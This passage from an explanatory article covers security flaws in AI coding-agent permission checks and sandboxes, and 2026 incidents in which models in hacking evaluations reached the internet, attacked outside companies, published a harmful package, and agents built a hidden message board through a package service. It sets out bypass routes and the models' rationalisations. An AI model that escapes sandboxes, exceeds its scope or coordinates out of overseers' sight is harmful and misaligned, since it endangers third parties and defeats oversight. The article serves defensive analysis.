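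Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, had a list of safe commands that it ran without approval. Researchers at Pillar Security found that the check relied on the command's name and didn't examine the arguments closely enough. Many programs that normally read or search have options that write files or start other programs, and the version-control program Git can also have side effects. OpenAI has patched this. Claude Code had a similar weakness in its handling of `find`, a search program that can also delete the files it finds. Since version 2.1.113, a general allow rule for `find` no longer approves deletion.

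### Rules that cover less than their authors think

The code can also work as designed while the user misunderstands the rule. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a software training project with two repositories, one for the code and one for teaching material full of fake credentials and deliberately insecure examples. A single dot in a deny rule made it guard the wrong repository. The agent worked around the rule, reported this to Bell Main more than once and apologized. The rule failed even though there was no attacker and the agent didn't hide anything.

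In a Claude Code permission rule, a path that begins with one slash starts at a location that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not at the root of the disk as in most programs. Anthropic gives the example of a deny rule for a `secrets` folder. If a user puts the rule in their personal settings, it protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory and leaves the `secrets` folder in their project unprotected.

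What a rule covers also changes between releases. Since version 2.1.257, file rules have also covered files that a command reads through a shell redirection. Two versions later, Anthropic extended the deny rules for reading files to more of the places where a command can name a file, including option values. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026), Anthropic withdrew this change the next day. An administrator who had read only the first set of release notes would have believed that the protection was still in place.

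### How much the checks protect in practice

Individual flaws are weak evidence of how well permission checks normally work. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement so far in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They first surveyed the scaffolds of 40 coding agents for ten kinds of security mechanism. Across the 400 pairs of agent and mechanism, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, and could not settle the remaining 112. Users had to turn on 109 of the 205 mechanisms themselves.

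They then tested nine of the mechanisms in six agents. They wrote 23 programming tasks and planted misleading material in each, such as maintenance notes saying that a work queue must be deleted. The user's instructions contained nothing misleading, and the agent could always finish the job without doing anything forbidden. They ran each task ten times per agent and setting, for 2,500 runs in total, and used the language model GLM-5.2 in all six agents. Afterward, separate programs inspected files, databases and network records to see whether the agent had done the work and whether any part of the attack had succeeded. The percentages below are shares of these checks, not of runs.

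| Mechanism turned on | Agents compared | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Work checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of denied commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
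| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |

Only automatic approval removes a protection. The others restrict the agent, and the two strongest restrictions also stopped much of the legitimate work. For example, an agent under network isolation could not download the packages its task required.

Denied-command lists worked very well. They also slightly raised the share of completed work, partly because some attacks had been spoiling the results by copying a secret key into a report. But only two tasks tested these lists, and the comparison of four agents leaves out two whose lists cannot be turned off. In one of those two, gptme, 40% of the attack checks succeeded with the list active.

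The two agents differed even more under path restriction, which the average does not show. In Codex CLI, the restriction cut successful attack checks from 40 out of 40 to none. In Claude Code, 39 out of 40 succeeded with or without it. This is likely because the attacks worked through helper scripts. Anthropic warns that its file rules do not cover scripts that open files themselves, whereas the Codex setting uses a sandbox to restrict writing.

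In one run with Qwen Code, an allowed-command list failed even though it matched commands correctly. Planted material told the agent to run an unauthorized checking script, and Qwen Code refused to run it because the script was not on the list. The agent finished the real work and then ran the script through the Python interpreter, which was on the list. All three attack checks succeeded. In another run, the agent completed the same task without the script.

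Zhu and colleagues point out that results from a single language model may not carry over to others. The study also leaves a gap on unreachable branches, because its tasks tempt an agent to do something forbidden but do not seem designed to push a permission check past its limits. A deny list with a fallback like the 50-part limit could have scored just as well, because only a very long command would have triggered the fallback.

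### Whether a prompt counts as protection

Some of the disagreement over these cases is about what a permission check should guarantee. The comment beside the 50-part limit called a prompt a safe default, and Anthropic's advice on the sandbox and bypassPermissions, described earlier, supports a version of that view. On this reading, a user who got a prompt instead of a refusal still had the final say, and someone who ran the agent without human approval outside a container had ignored a condition that Anthropic had stated.

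Adversa AI replies, without giving figures, that asking a human is not a security boundary, because in production either nobody is watching or people approve everything. Zhu and colleagues used a second language model to answer the approval prompts, so they did not measure how people behave. The share of successful attack checks ranged from none in Qwen Code to 82% in Codex CLI. The reviewer was the same throughout and could only stop actions submitted for approval, so the difference probably has a lot to do with which actions each agent submits.

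The vendor's case is weaker for the 50-part limit than for prompts in general. Anthropic says that "deny rules prevent Claude Code from using the specified tool", which is a stronger promise than a warning. Its changelog also lists later cases where a denial became a prompt as bugs that it fixed. Companies can set deny rules centrally so that individual developers cannot override them. If such a rule turns into a prompt, the developer it was meant to restrict can approve the action.

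However, Anthropic lets some user-installed add-ons, called mods, approve tool calls that a deny rule refuses. By default, mods cannot do this on a machine with centrally managed settings or in a session under a company login. Allowing it elsewhere makes some sense, since a person who owns the machine and wrote the rule may also choose to overrule it. But Anthropic notes that a session running on an API key, which automated jobs often use, does not count as a company login. Without managed settings, the same call can therefore be refused on a developer's laptop under a company login and approved in an overnight build that uses an API key, even with the same deny rule and mod.

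## Sandbox settings that assumed a state of the machine

A sandbox, unlike a permission check, doesn't depend on how the model words a command. But ordinary code in the scaffold first has to set up the sandbox on a machine its developers have never seen. In several products, this code worked on typical machines but failed on slightly unusual ones, such as one with a missing file.

### How a scaffold builds a sandbox

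Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use Seatbelt, a sandboxing system built into macOS, and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. The scaffold translates the user's settings into instructions for these systems. Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe much the same process.

The scaffold first sets where commands may write. By default, both products allow writing to the folder the user is working in and to a place for temporary files. Reading is less restricted, and in Claude Code a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole disk unless the user limits read access.

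Some files inside the writable folders stay read-only because other programs take instructions from them. Claude Code's settings are an example. They can contain hooks, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, so a command that could edit the settings could give itself more access.

Codex blocks all network connections by default. Claude Code sends them through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each hostname against a list of permitted hosts.

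Each of these settings depends on something being true of the machine.

| Setting | Intended effect | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Writable folder | Commands can write here and nowhere else | The path leads to the folder the user meant, and nothing outside the sandbox runs what commands write there |
| Protected file | Commands can't change this file | The list includes every file that matters, and protection works even if the file doesn't exist yet |
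| Permitted hosts | Commands can connect only to these names | Each name still leads to an acceptable address, and an empty list means "none" |
| Sandbox on | Every command runs inside | The machine has the necessary programs, and the model can't turn the sandbox off |

The right-hand column covers E, the environment assumptions. The scaffold may check some of these conditions when a session starts, but the agent then changes the machine throughout the session.

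In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The tools that read and edit files directly run outside it and follow the permission rules instead.

### Missing files and empty lists

Until version 2.1.2, Claude Code's Linux sandbox protected a project's main settings file only if the file existed at start-up. The folder containing it was writable, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Code in the sandbox could therefore create the missing file and add hooks, which Claude Code would run with the user's full access the next time it started. The entry rates the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. The sandbox did explicitly protect a second settings file in the same folder, so the developers had evidently thought about the danger.

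Perhaps they reasoned that a missing file has no contents to protect. Bubblewrap also can't protect a missing file directly, because it protects a path by mounting something over it, and the mount needs an existing target. Claude Code now solves this by putting an empty, read-only placeholder at the path while a sandboxed command runs. If something kills the session before Claude Code can clean up, the placeholder stays behind. This fails closed, but it is a nuisance because later sessions can't save a permission choice there.

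Codex had the opposite problem with writable folders, treating a configured folder that didn't exist as a fatal error. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), this was too strict, because people share one configuration between machines and a folder may exist on only some of them. Since March 2026, Codex has skipped missing writable folders, which is safe because it leaves the agent with less access. Codex's Linux sandbox still blocks protected paths that don't exist, since ignoring a prohibition would give the agent more access.

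Rules about groups of files raise the same difficulty. A Codex user can hide every file whose name fits a pattern, such as the `.env` files in which developers often keep passwords. On macOS, Codex passes the pattern to Seatbelt, which can apply it to any file name. On Linux, Codex searches for existing files that match and hides each one, so it only hides files that were on the disk when it searched. If the search program runs into an error, the set-up fails closed rather than silently leaving the files readable.

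Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox on the open-source package sandbox-runtime. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the package did not properly enforce network limits if the user's policy listed no permitted hosts. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

An empty list is ambiguous. It can mean that the user wants no connections at all, or that the user hasn't set up any network limits. The following invented code shows how easily a programmer can confuse the two:

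```
if length(allowed_hosts) > 0:            // guard condition
    start_network_filter(allowed_hosts)
// if the list is empty, no filter starts
```

Removing a host from the list should never give commands more access. If reach(H) is the set of hosts that commands can contact when the list is H, then for any two lists:

> H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⟹ reach(H₁) ⊆ reach(H₂)

The invented code satisfies this rule while the list shrinks from a hundred hosts to one, but when the user removes the last host, the whole internet becomes reachable. A developer who always tests with one or two permitted hosts would never see this failure.

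GitLab rates the real flaw 2.3 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 1.8 on a newer scale. GitLab's score is based on the assumption that an attacker already has high privileges on the machine. That seems too lenient for a coding agent, because text on a web page can influence which commands it runs. The flaw also affected anyone who had left the list empty to get the strictest setting.

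In current products, what an empty list of allowed hosts does still depends on other settings. In Codex, an empty list blocks all outside hosts only if the user has turned on the feature that enforces the list. If that feature is off and network access is on, commands can connect anywhere. Claude Code's list also starts empty. In an ordinary session, the user decides whether to allow each new host, but in bypassPermissions mode Claude Code allows the connection unless one of two stricter settings is on.

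### Values the model could choose

Codex lets the model choose the working folder for each shell command. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could also treat that folder as the writable one, even if it lay outside the folder where the user had started the session. The block on network access still worked. *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, puts the flaw's severity at 8.6.

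The mistake was easy to miss because in ordinary use the model would name a folder inside the project. But the boundary moved whenever the model named a folder elsewhere, by accident or because of something it had read. The developers had treated the boundary's location as part of E, although it was part of I, the inputs. Since version 0.39.0, Codex has based the boundary on the folder where the user started the session. It also converts the path to a standard form before checking it, so two spellings of one location count as the same.

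OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent, let the model turn off the sandbox for a command by setting a parameter of the shell tool. The default settings permitted commands outside the sandbox, so a model misled by text it had read could run any command unsandboxed (NVD's *CVE-2026-42074 Detail*). The flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3. The project's threat model, its statement of whom and what it trusts, already classed the model as untrusted. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) dates from 12 May, and the developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.1.

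Claude Code has a parameter with the same name and includes it deliberately, because some development tools don't work inside the sandbox. When a command fails there, the model may ask to run it again outside the sandbox, so the protection depends on who approves the request.

| Permission mode | Who approves a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user, through a prompt |
| Auto | A classifier that reviews the command |
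| dontAsk | Nobody: Claude Code refuses |
| bypassPermissions | Nobody: the command runs |

An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A user who wrote the rule assuming the command would be sandboxed may not realize this.

Users can disable these retries. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could enable them again. That file comes with the project, so a stranger who shared a project could override the choice of anyone who downloaded it. Since that version, a user's decision to disable retries has taken precedence.

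### The gap between check and use

Several of these flaws involve a fact that was true when the scaffold checked it and false when the scaffold relied on it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Suppose the program checks a fact P at time t₁ and relies on it at a later time t₂:

> P(t₁) and nothing changes P between t₁ and t₂ ⟹ P(t₂)

The check establishes only the first condition. The second is an environment assumption, and the agent is often what breaks it. Claude Code checked for the missing settings file at start-up, and the harm came at the next start, perhaps days later. The skipped check on the Therac-25 mattered only if the operator pressed a button at one exact moment, whereas a coding agent may have a whole session to change a file.

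In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and traced many of the problems in them to four root causes. One is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Examples include a permission that outlives its subtask and a tool whose description changes after the user approves it. Rashidi presents the grouping into four causes as an interpretation.

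Direct measurements are scarce, and only two of the 39 papers are mainly about this kind of flaw. One tested agents on 66 tasks and found that combining three countermeasures reduced the share of runs containing such a flaw from 12% to 8%. The other found the flaw to be common in ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, where a page can change after the agent has decided what to click.

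Rashidi also discusses two repaired flaws in the dialog where Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project. Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code could run the project's code before the user had answered. A separate flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed. Rashidi treats the first flaw as the same kind of race, but it fits that description only loosely because the use came before the check. The program needed to wait for the user's answer, and checking again later would not have helped.

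When the check does come first, a program can repeat it at the moment of use, prevent changes in between, or make sure that it uses exactly what it checked. This can be hard with hostnames. Before Codex's proxy permits a hostname, it looks up its address and refuses if the lookup fails or the address belongs to a private network. But the hostname's owner can change the address just after the check. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and that a complete solution would require Codex to pin the connection to the address it looked up. OpenAI advises anyone who expects such hostile changes to add network controls at a lower level.

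Claude Code added a similar check in version 2.1.284. Earlier versions connected to whatever address a permitted hostname resolved to, even one on the user's own machine.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

A sandbox can work as designed and still fail to protect the machine. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings by the company Pillar Security in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent only had to write a file that a program outside the sandbox would later trust.

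A coding agent has to be able to write in the project folder to do its job. Code editors and other development tools automatically read many of the files there, and some of these files specify programs to run. If an agent writes such a file, a tool outside the sandbox may run the program with the user's full access, even though the agent itself never left the sandbox. The mistaken assumption is that an agent that can write only inside the project can't affect anything outside it. Cohen and colleagues point out that people used to write these files themselves and review them in the usual way, so it was reasonable for tools to trust them.

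Four of the seven findings clearly fit this pattern. The other three were a background service outside the sandbox that agents could ask to do work for them, a macOS sandbox profile that permitted everything it did not expressly forbid, and the flaw in Codex's list of safe commands described earlier. Cohen and colleagues' claim that "almost every case" resulted from something the agent wrote is therefore a little too broad.

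| Product | Finding | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Three kinds of trusted file | Fixed, two of them in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | List of safe commands | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward for a high-severity bug |
| Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | Background service | Fixed |
| Antigravity | One kind of trusted file, and the macOS profile | Google accepted both reports but lowered their rating |

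The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* says Google "downgraded its two and moved on". Google filed both vulnerabilities under "Other valid security vulnerabilities" and rated them lower because they are difficult to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a project that contains hidden instructions for the agent. Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either.

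Difficulty is a legitimate part of a severity rating and helps a company decide what to repair first. But a sandbox is mainly meant to limit the damage after something has misled the agent, so if Google discounts a flaw because someone must first mislead the agent, it discounts the situation the sandbox is for. The organizers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, took a stricter view. According to Rashidi, entries had to work through something the contestant controlled, such as a project or a web page, during ordinary use of the agent. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

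Pillar sells a product that monitors how other programs use the files an agent writes, so it benefits from attention to this problem. The vendors' fixes are better evidence that the flaws were real than Pillar's own account. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that the security company Cymulate had published a similar method before Pillar did, earlier in the year.

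Anthropic's list of protected files now includes Claude Code's own settings, the settings folders of two families of code editor, the scripts that Git runs automatically, and the files a shell reads when it starts. Users can't exempt any of these individually. But the list is complete only if Anthropic knows every file that other programs trust. If a developer installs an editor extension that takes instructions from a file not on the list, that file is unprotected, even though nobody has changed the sandbox.

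Users can create a similar gap by excluding commands from Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an excluded command runs a script in the project folder, the model can edit that script before the command runs it outside the sandbox.

### When the sandbox cannot start

All of this assumes a sandbox exists. Bubblewrap may be missing, or the operating system may not support it, and products handle these cases differently.

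| Product | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, by default | Runs commands without a sandbox |
| Claude Code with the setting `failIfUnavailable` | Exits at start-up |
| Codex on Linux, if bubblewrap is missing | Warns the user and tries a bundled substitute |
| Codex on WSL1, an old system for running Linux programs on Windows | Shell commands fail |
| Devin's command-line agent, with the sandbox on | Refuses to start |

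An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation adds that Claude Code shows a warning before it continues without a sandbox. The warning helps if someone is there to read it.

The bundled substitute in Codex needs a Linux feature that some systems restrict. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex also warns users if the substitute can't use this feature. On WSL1, which lacks the feature, commands used to fail with an obscure error. OpenAI made the reason explicit in April 2026.

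Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, refuses to start whether the user or an administrator turned the sandbox on. It also keeps a command in the sandbox if it can't parse the command well enough to tell whether a user's exclusion applies.

A sandbox can also start only partly. In Bike4Mind, a smaller product, the command to enable the sandbox can succeed even when the network proxy fails to start, which leaves network filtering inactive. The program reports that there is no proxy, but a user who checks only that the sandbox is on could easily miss this.

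Anthropic's default is defensible because permission rules still apply to commands outside the sandbox, so in Manual mode the user goes back to approving them. A product that refuses to start may also push people toward a worse alternative. David Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. Devin's documentation warns administrators that if they make the sandbox compulsory, employees on Windows won't be able to use the program.

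The case is weaker for unattended runs. In bypassPermissions mode there are no routine prompts to fall back on, so the container or virtual machine around the agent has to provide the protection. Similarly, when Codex's own sandbox can't work inside a container, OpenAI advises setting up the container to provide the isolation and then running Codex inside it with full access. Whether this is safe depends on how the container is configured, which Codex doesn't control.

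A developer can also easily lose the sandbox without noticing. Seatbelt comes with macOS, so a developer can turn on Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac without installing anything. If the developer copies those settings to a Linux server that lacks bubblewrap, Claude Code will run there without a sandbox unless the settings include `failIfUnavailable`.

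## Test environments wrongly believed to be cut off from the internet

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can hack. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has to break into a target machine on a practice network and find a piece of hidden text, the "flag". The filters that stop a released model from hacking would spoil the measurement, so testers turn them off. They consider this acceptable because the practice network has no way out. What they need to be true at all times is:

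> safeguards are on, or the environment is sealed

Once the safeguards are off, safety depends on the test environment being cut off from the internet. This is an environment assumption like those in the previous section, but more harm can follow if it is wrong. In the summer of 2026, several companies learned that this assumption had been false.

### A connection that two companies thought was closed

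In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which the company thought its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model broke into an outside organization's systems. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. The earliest of the six runs dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

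Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that realistic exercises sometimes include controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. It now plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers. The plan suggests that the two companies had no shared written statement of what was connected to what.

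Trying to contact an outside address before the run would probably have exposed the problem, since the connection was presumably there from the start. The harmful behavior, by contrast, appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns in, according to Irregular. But the tester would have had to try from the right machines. In one incident the model's own container was connected, while in another the model reached the internet through the target machines.

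Irregular also assumed that a company name it had invented for one exercise was not in use. It had checked that no real company used the name, but it missed a little-known real website. Even a perfect check could become outdated, because people register new domain names all the time. An invented name can become a real one without any change to the exercise, much as the 100-path branch becomes reachable when someone raises a cap in another file.

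Anthropic's count was also too low. In a September follow-up, the company reported that its first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The first review had covered the runs where the company believed access was possible, so it partly relied on the kind of belief it was meant to check. The second search looked for signs of actual internet access in about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed such signs and found no further case of similar severity.

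Meta reported a similar incident on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), an error by a testing partner gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access, and the model hacked another company. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) identifies the partner as Irregular. Irregular says the disclosures after 30 July all refer to the issue Anthropic had already described, so Meta's case adds little independent evidence about how often such mistakes happen. Irregular also traces the issue to a single exercise, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account that each of the first three incidents involved a different one.

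### How a false statement shaped the models' reading of the evidence

The connection let the models out, and the sentence in the prompt influenced what they made of it. Practice networks often contain realistic fake companies, so a realistic website is weak evidence that a company exists. Bayes' rule shows why the prompt matters so much:

> odds(real | evidence) = odds(real) × P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | simulated)

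A model that accepts the statement "you have no internet access" starts with odds close to zero that any internet it sees is real. If simulations are usually good, most of what the model sees is about as likely in a simulation as on the real internet, so the evidence barely changes those odds. The model can then examine much of the real internet and still conclude that someone built it for the exercise.

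Anthropic gave roughly this explanation in its July account. But the three models responded differently from one another as signs accumulated that the environment was real.

| Model | What its written reasoning concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The target was a real company, but attacking it was part of the exercise | Carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The internet might be real, then that it must be simulated | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and prepared another |
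| An internal research model (one run) | The internet was a complete replica, then that one target was a real company | Broke into outside systems, then stopped |

Opus 4.7 reasoned that the company must be in scope because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. The exercise's designers had made much the same assumption, that anything the model could reach was part of the test. In later experiments, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized.

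In July Anthropic found it encouraging, with caveats, that its newest model was the one that stopped, but the September assessment made this look more like luck. Researchers replayed the run from the point where the research model recognized a real company, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The model had gone looking for other targets because its assigned one shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the task was finished. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone.

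Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the run separately, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of the results. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies saw each result without the rest of the run, and a reader who has not been told "there is no internet" should start with a different estimate of how likely the system is to be real.

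Two other results are harder to explain by the prompt. Researchers paused the run at various points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. For long stretches later, almost none did, although the prompt had not changed and there was more evidence that the systems were real. The researchers also edited the transcript just before that commitment to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. This suggests that a false belief was not driving the behavior.

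When the edited transcript instead stated flatly that a host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. It says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed when its main evidence was what Claude had written. The newer findings are also limited because they come from edited replays that other language models graded.

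### A package service with its own connection

OpenAI's test environment had no open connection of this kind. But its agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service that it hosted internally. The service downloaded packages from public registries and passed them on. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages, and a week later it stressed that the models had no direct internet access. That was true, but "direct" matters here:

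> sandbox → package service → internet

Removing a sandbox's direct connection to the internet doesn't isolate it if it can still reach the internet through other systems. In one such case, the sandbox was deliberately connected through a package service, whose own code was supposed to stop agents from using it for anything except packages.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows several assumptions failing over about two months.

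| What OpenAI had assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents use the package service only to install software | From 12 May, agents left notes for one another there |
| Agents in separate runs can't affect each other | The notes grew into a message board, where agents shared discoveries |
| No direct connection means no connection | By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service |
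| Rebuilding the service removes the problem | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again and had a new message board |

Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for solutions to their test tasks broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that outage did not realize that the message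 board existed or how significant it was, although the June responders had already identified it.

OpenAI does not explain the June decision in detail. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is expected to set off alarms about hacking, so they tell staff little. Irregular describes the same problem with its own logs, which are full of suspicious activity because the models are doing what testers asked. Staff who believe the environment is sealed will take an attack inside it as a sign that the test is working. The belief that justified turning off the safeguards may also have made the remaining alarm easier to dismiss.

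The tasks gave agents a reason to try to get past the barrier. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. An earlier agent had tried to get around the restrictions because its spreadsheet task depended on linked files it could not open. Like the research model whose target switched itself off, these agents had no legitimate way to finish.

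OpenAI drew two main security lessons. The first is that each protection needs several independent controls behind it, so that one compromised service does not open a route to the internet. The second is that a guarantee such as "nothing in here can reach the internet" can stop being true, because production systems change quickly and several unrelated edits can together create a gap. OpenAI recommends testing such guarantees continuously by trying to break them.

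### Open paths and broken barriers

News reports described nearly all of these cases as escapes, which hides the difference between an open path, where nothing stops the traffic, and a broken barrier, where the model gets through by finding a flaw in a control that blocks ordinary attempts.

*Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, a Reuters story from August 2026 carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, reports that the Chinese company's model Kimi K3 "bypassed" a sandbox developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). That word can mislead, because a misconfiguration had left outbound internet access open, according to The Next Web (2026). The model used that access to download the answers from a public website and did not attack anyone. The US firm Frontier Security ran the test on its own, using software that AISI gives away (Insurance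 Journal, 2026). Frontier blamed a leak in the sandbox, while AISI pointed to the responsibilities of people who use its software (eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports both positions). The two organizations seem to have had different ideas about who was making sure that the sandbox blocked internet access.

| Case | How the model reached the internet | Would a simple connection test have revealed it? |
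|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Meta | Open path | Probably, from the right machines |
| Moonshot | Open path | Probably |
| OpenAI | Broken barrier, using previously unknown flaws in the package service | No, because the controls refused ordinary attempts |

An open path means a statement in E, the environment assumptions, was false. OpenAI's mistake had more to do with I, the set of permitted inputs. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the package service worked well for the requests people normally send, but the agents could send any request the service would accept.

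The distinction between an open path and a broken barrier is not perfectly sharp. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with credentials the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw, so that part of the incident was an open path. The distinction still affects the repair, because testers can find an open path with a checklist but have to plan for a broken barrier without knowing where the flaw will be. Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests suggests that open paths may be more common. In the tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the review found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

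### What the companies changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had depended mostly on one protection, a correctly configured environment. The company paused its hacking tests and resumed them under new rules, which it also asks outside testers to follow.

- By default the sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, and testers verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision.
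- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, since a model with a dead target tends to look elsewhere.
- The prompt says which systems and actions are in scope.
- A live monitor that knows the scope watches the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes outside it.

Anthropic added a classifier to its own environments to look for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before the tool call runs, a change from reviewing a sample of transcripts afterward.

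The prompts also changed from claims to instructions. The old wording described the environment, and the description could be wrong. An instruction does not depend on the configuration in the same way:

| Wording | If the network is closed | If someone has left it open |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not have internet access" | True | False, and it implies that anything the model reaches is part of the exercise |
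| "You should not access the internet" | Changes little | Still forbids the access |

This improvement takes little effort, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that it offers only weak protection by itself. When researchers inserted a reminder about scope into the Mythos 5 transcript immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The actual run contained more than 1,800 actions. An instruction at the beginning might do better than these figures suggest, because the replays started after the model had already gone off course, but it can't be relied on to stay effective through a day of continuous work.

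Monitors can also repeat the model's mistake. In September Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from these incidents. But a different set, which reads the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks network traffic doesn't have this weakness.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and now puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation. It also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every tool-using evaluation of its more capable models. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring methods knowing about the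 incident. The alert on 27 June did not lead to action. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Faulty set-ups and faulty models

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There is a good case for this, because the models used no previously unknown flaws to get out and pursued no goal beyond the exercise, and the safeguards on Anthropic's released products would have blocked what they did. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) similarly describes "avoidable security mistakes" by the people who build these systems. Katie Moussouris, who founded a security company, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the labs had not been monitoring their models in real time.

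The trouble with this argument is that it works equally well in the other direction. The harm required three things at once:

> harm ⟹ connection open ∧ safeguards off ∧ model proceeds

Removing any one of the three factors would have prevented the incidents. A sealed environment would have been enough, and so would a model that stopped when it encountered a real company's data.

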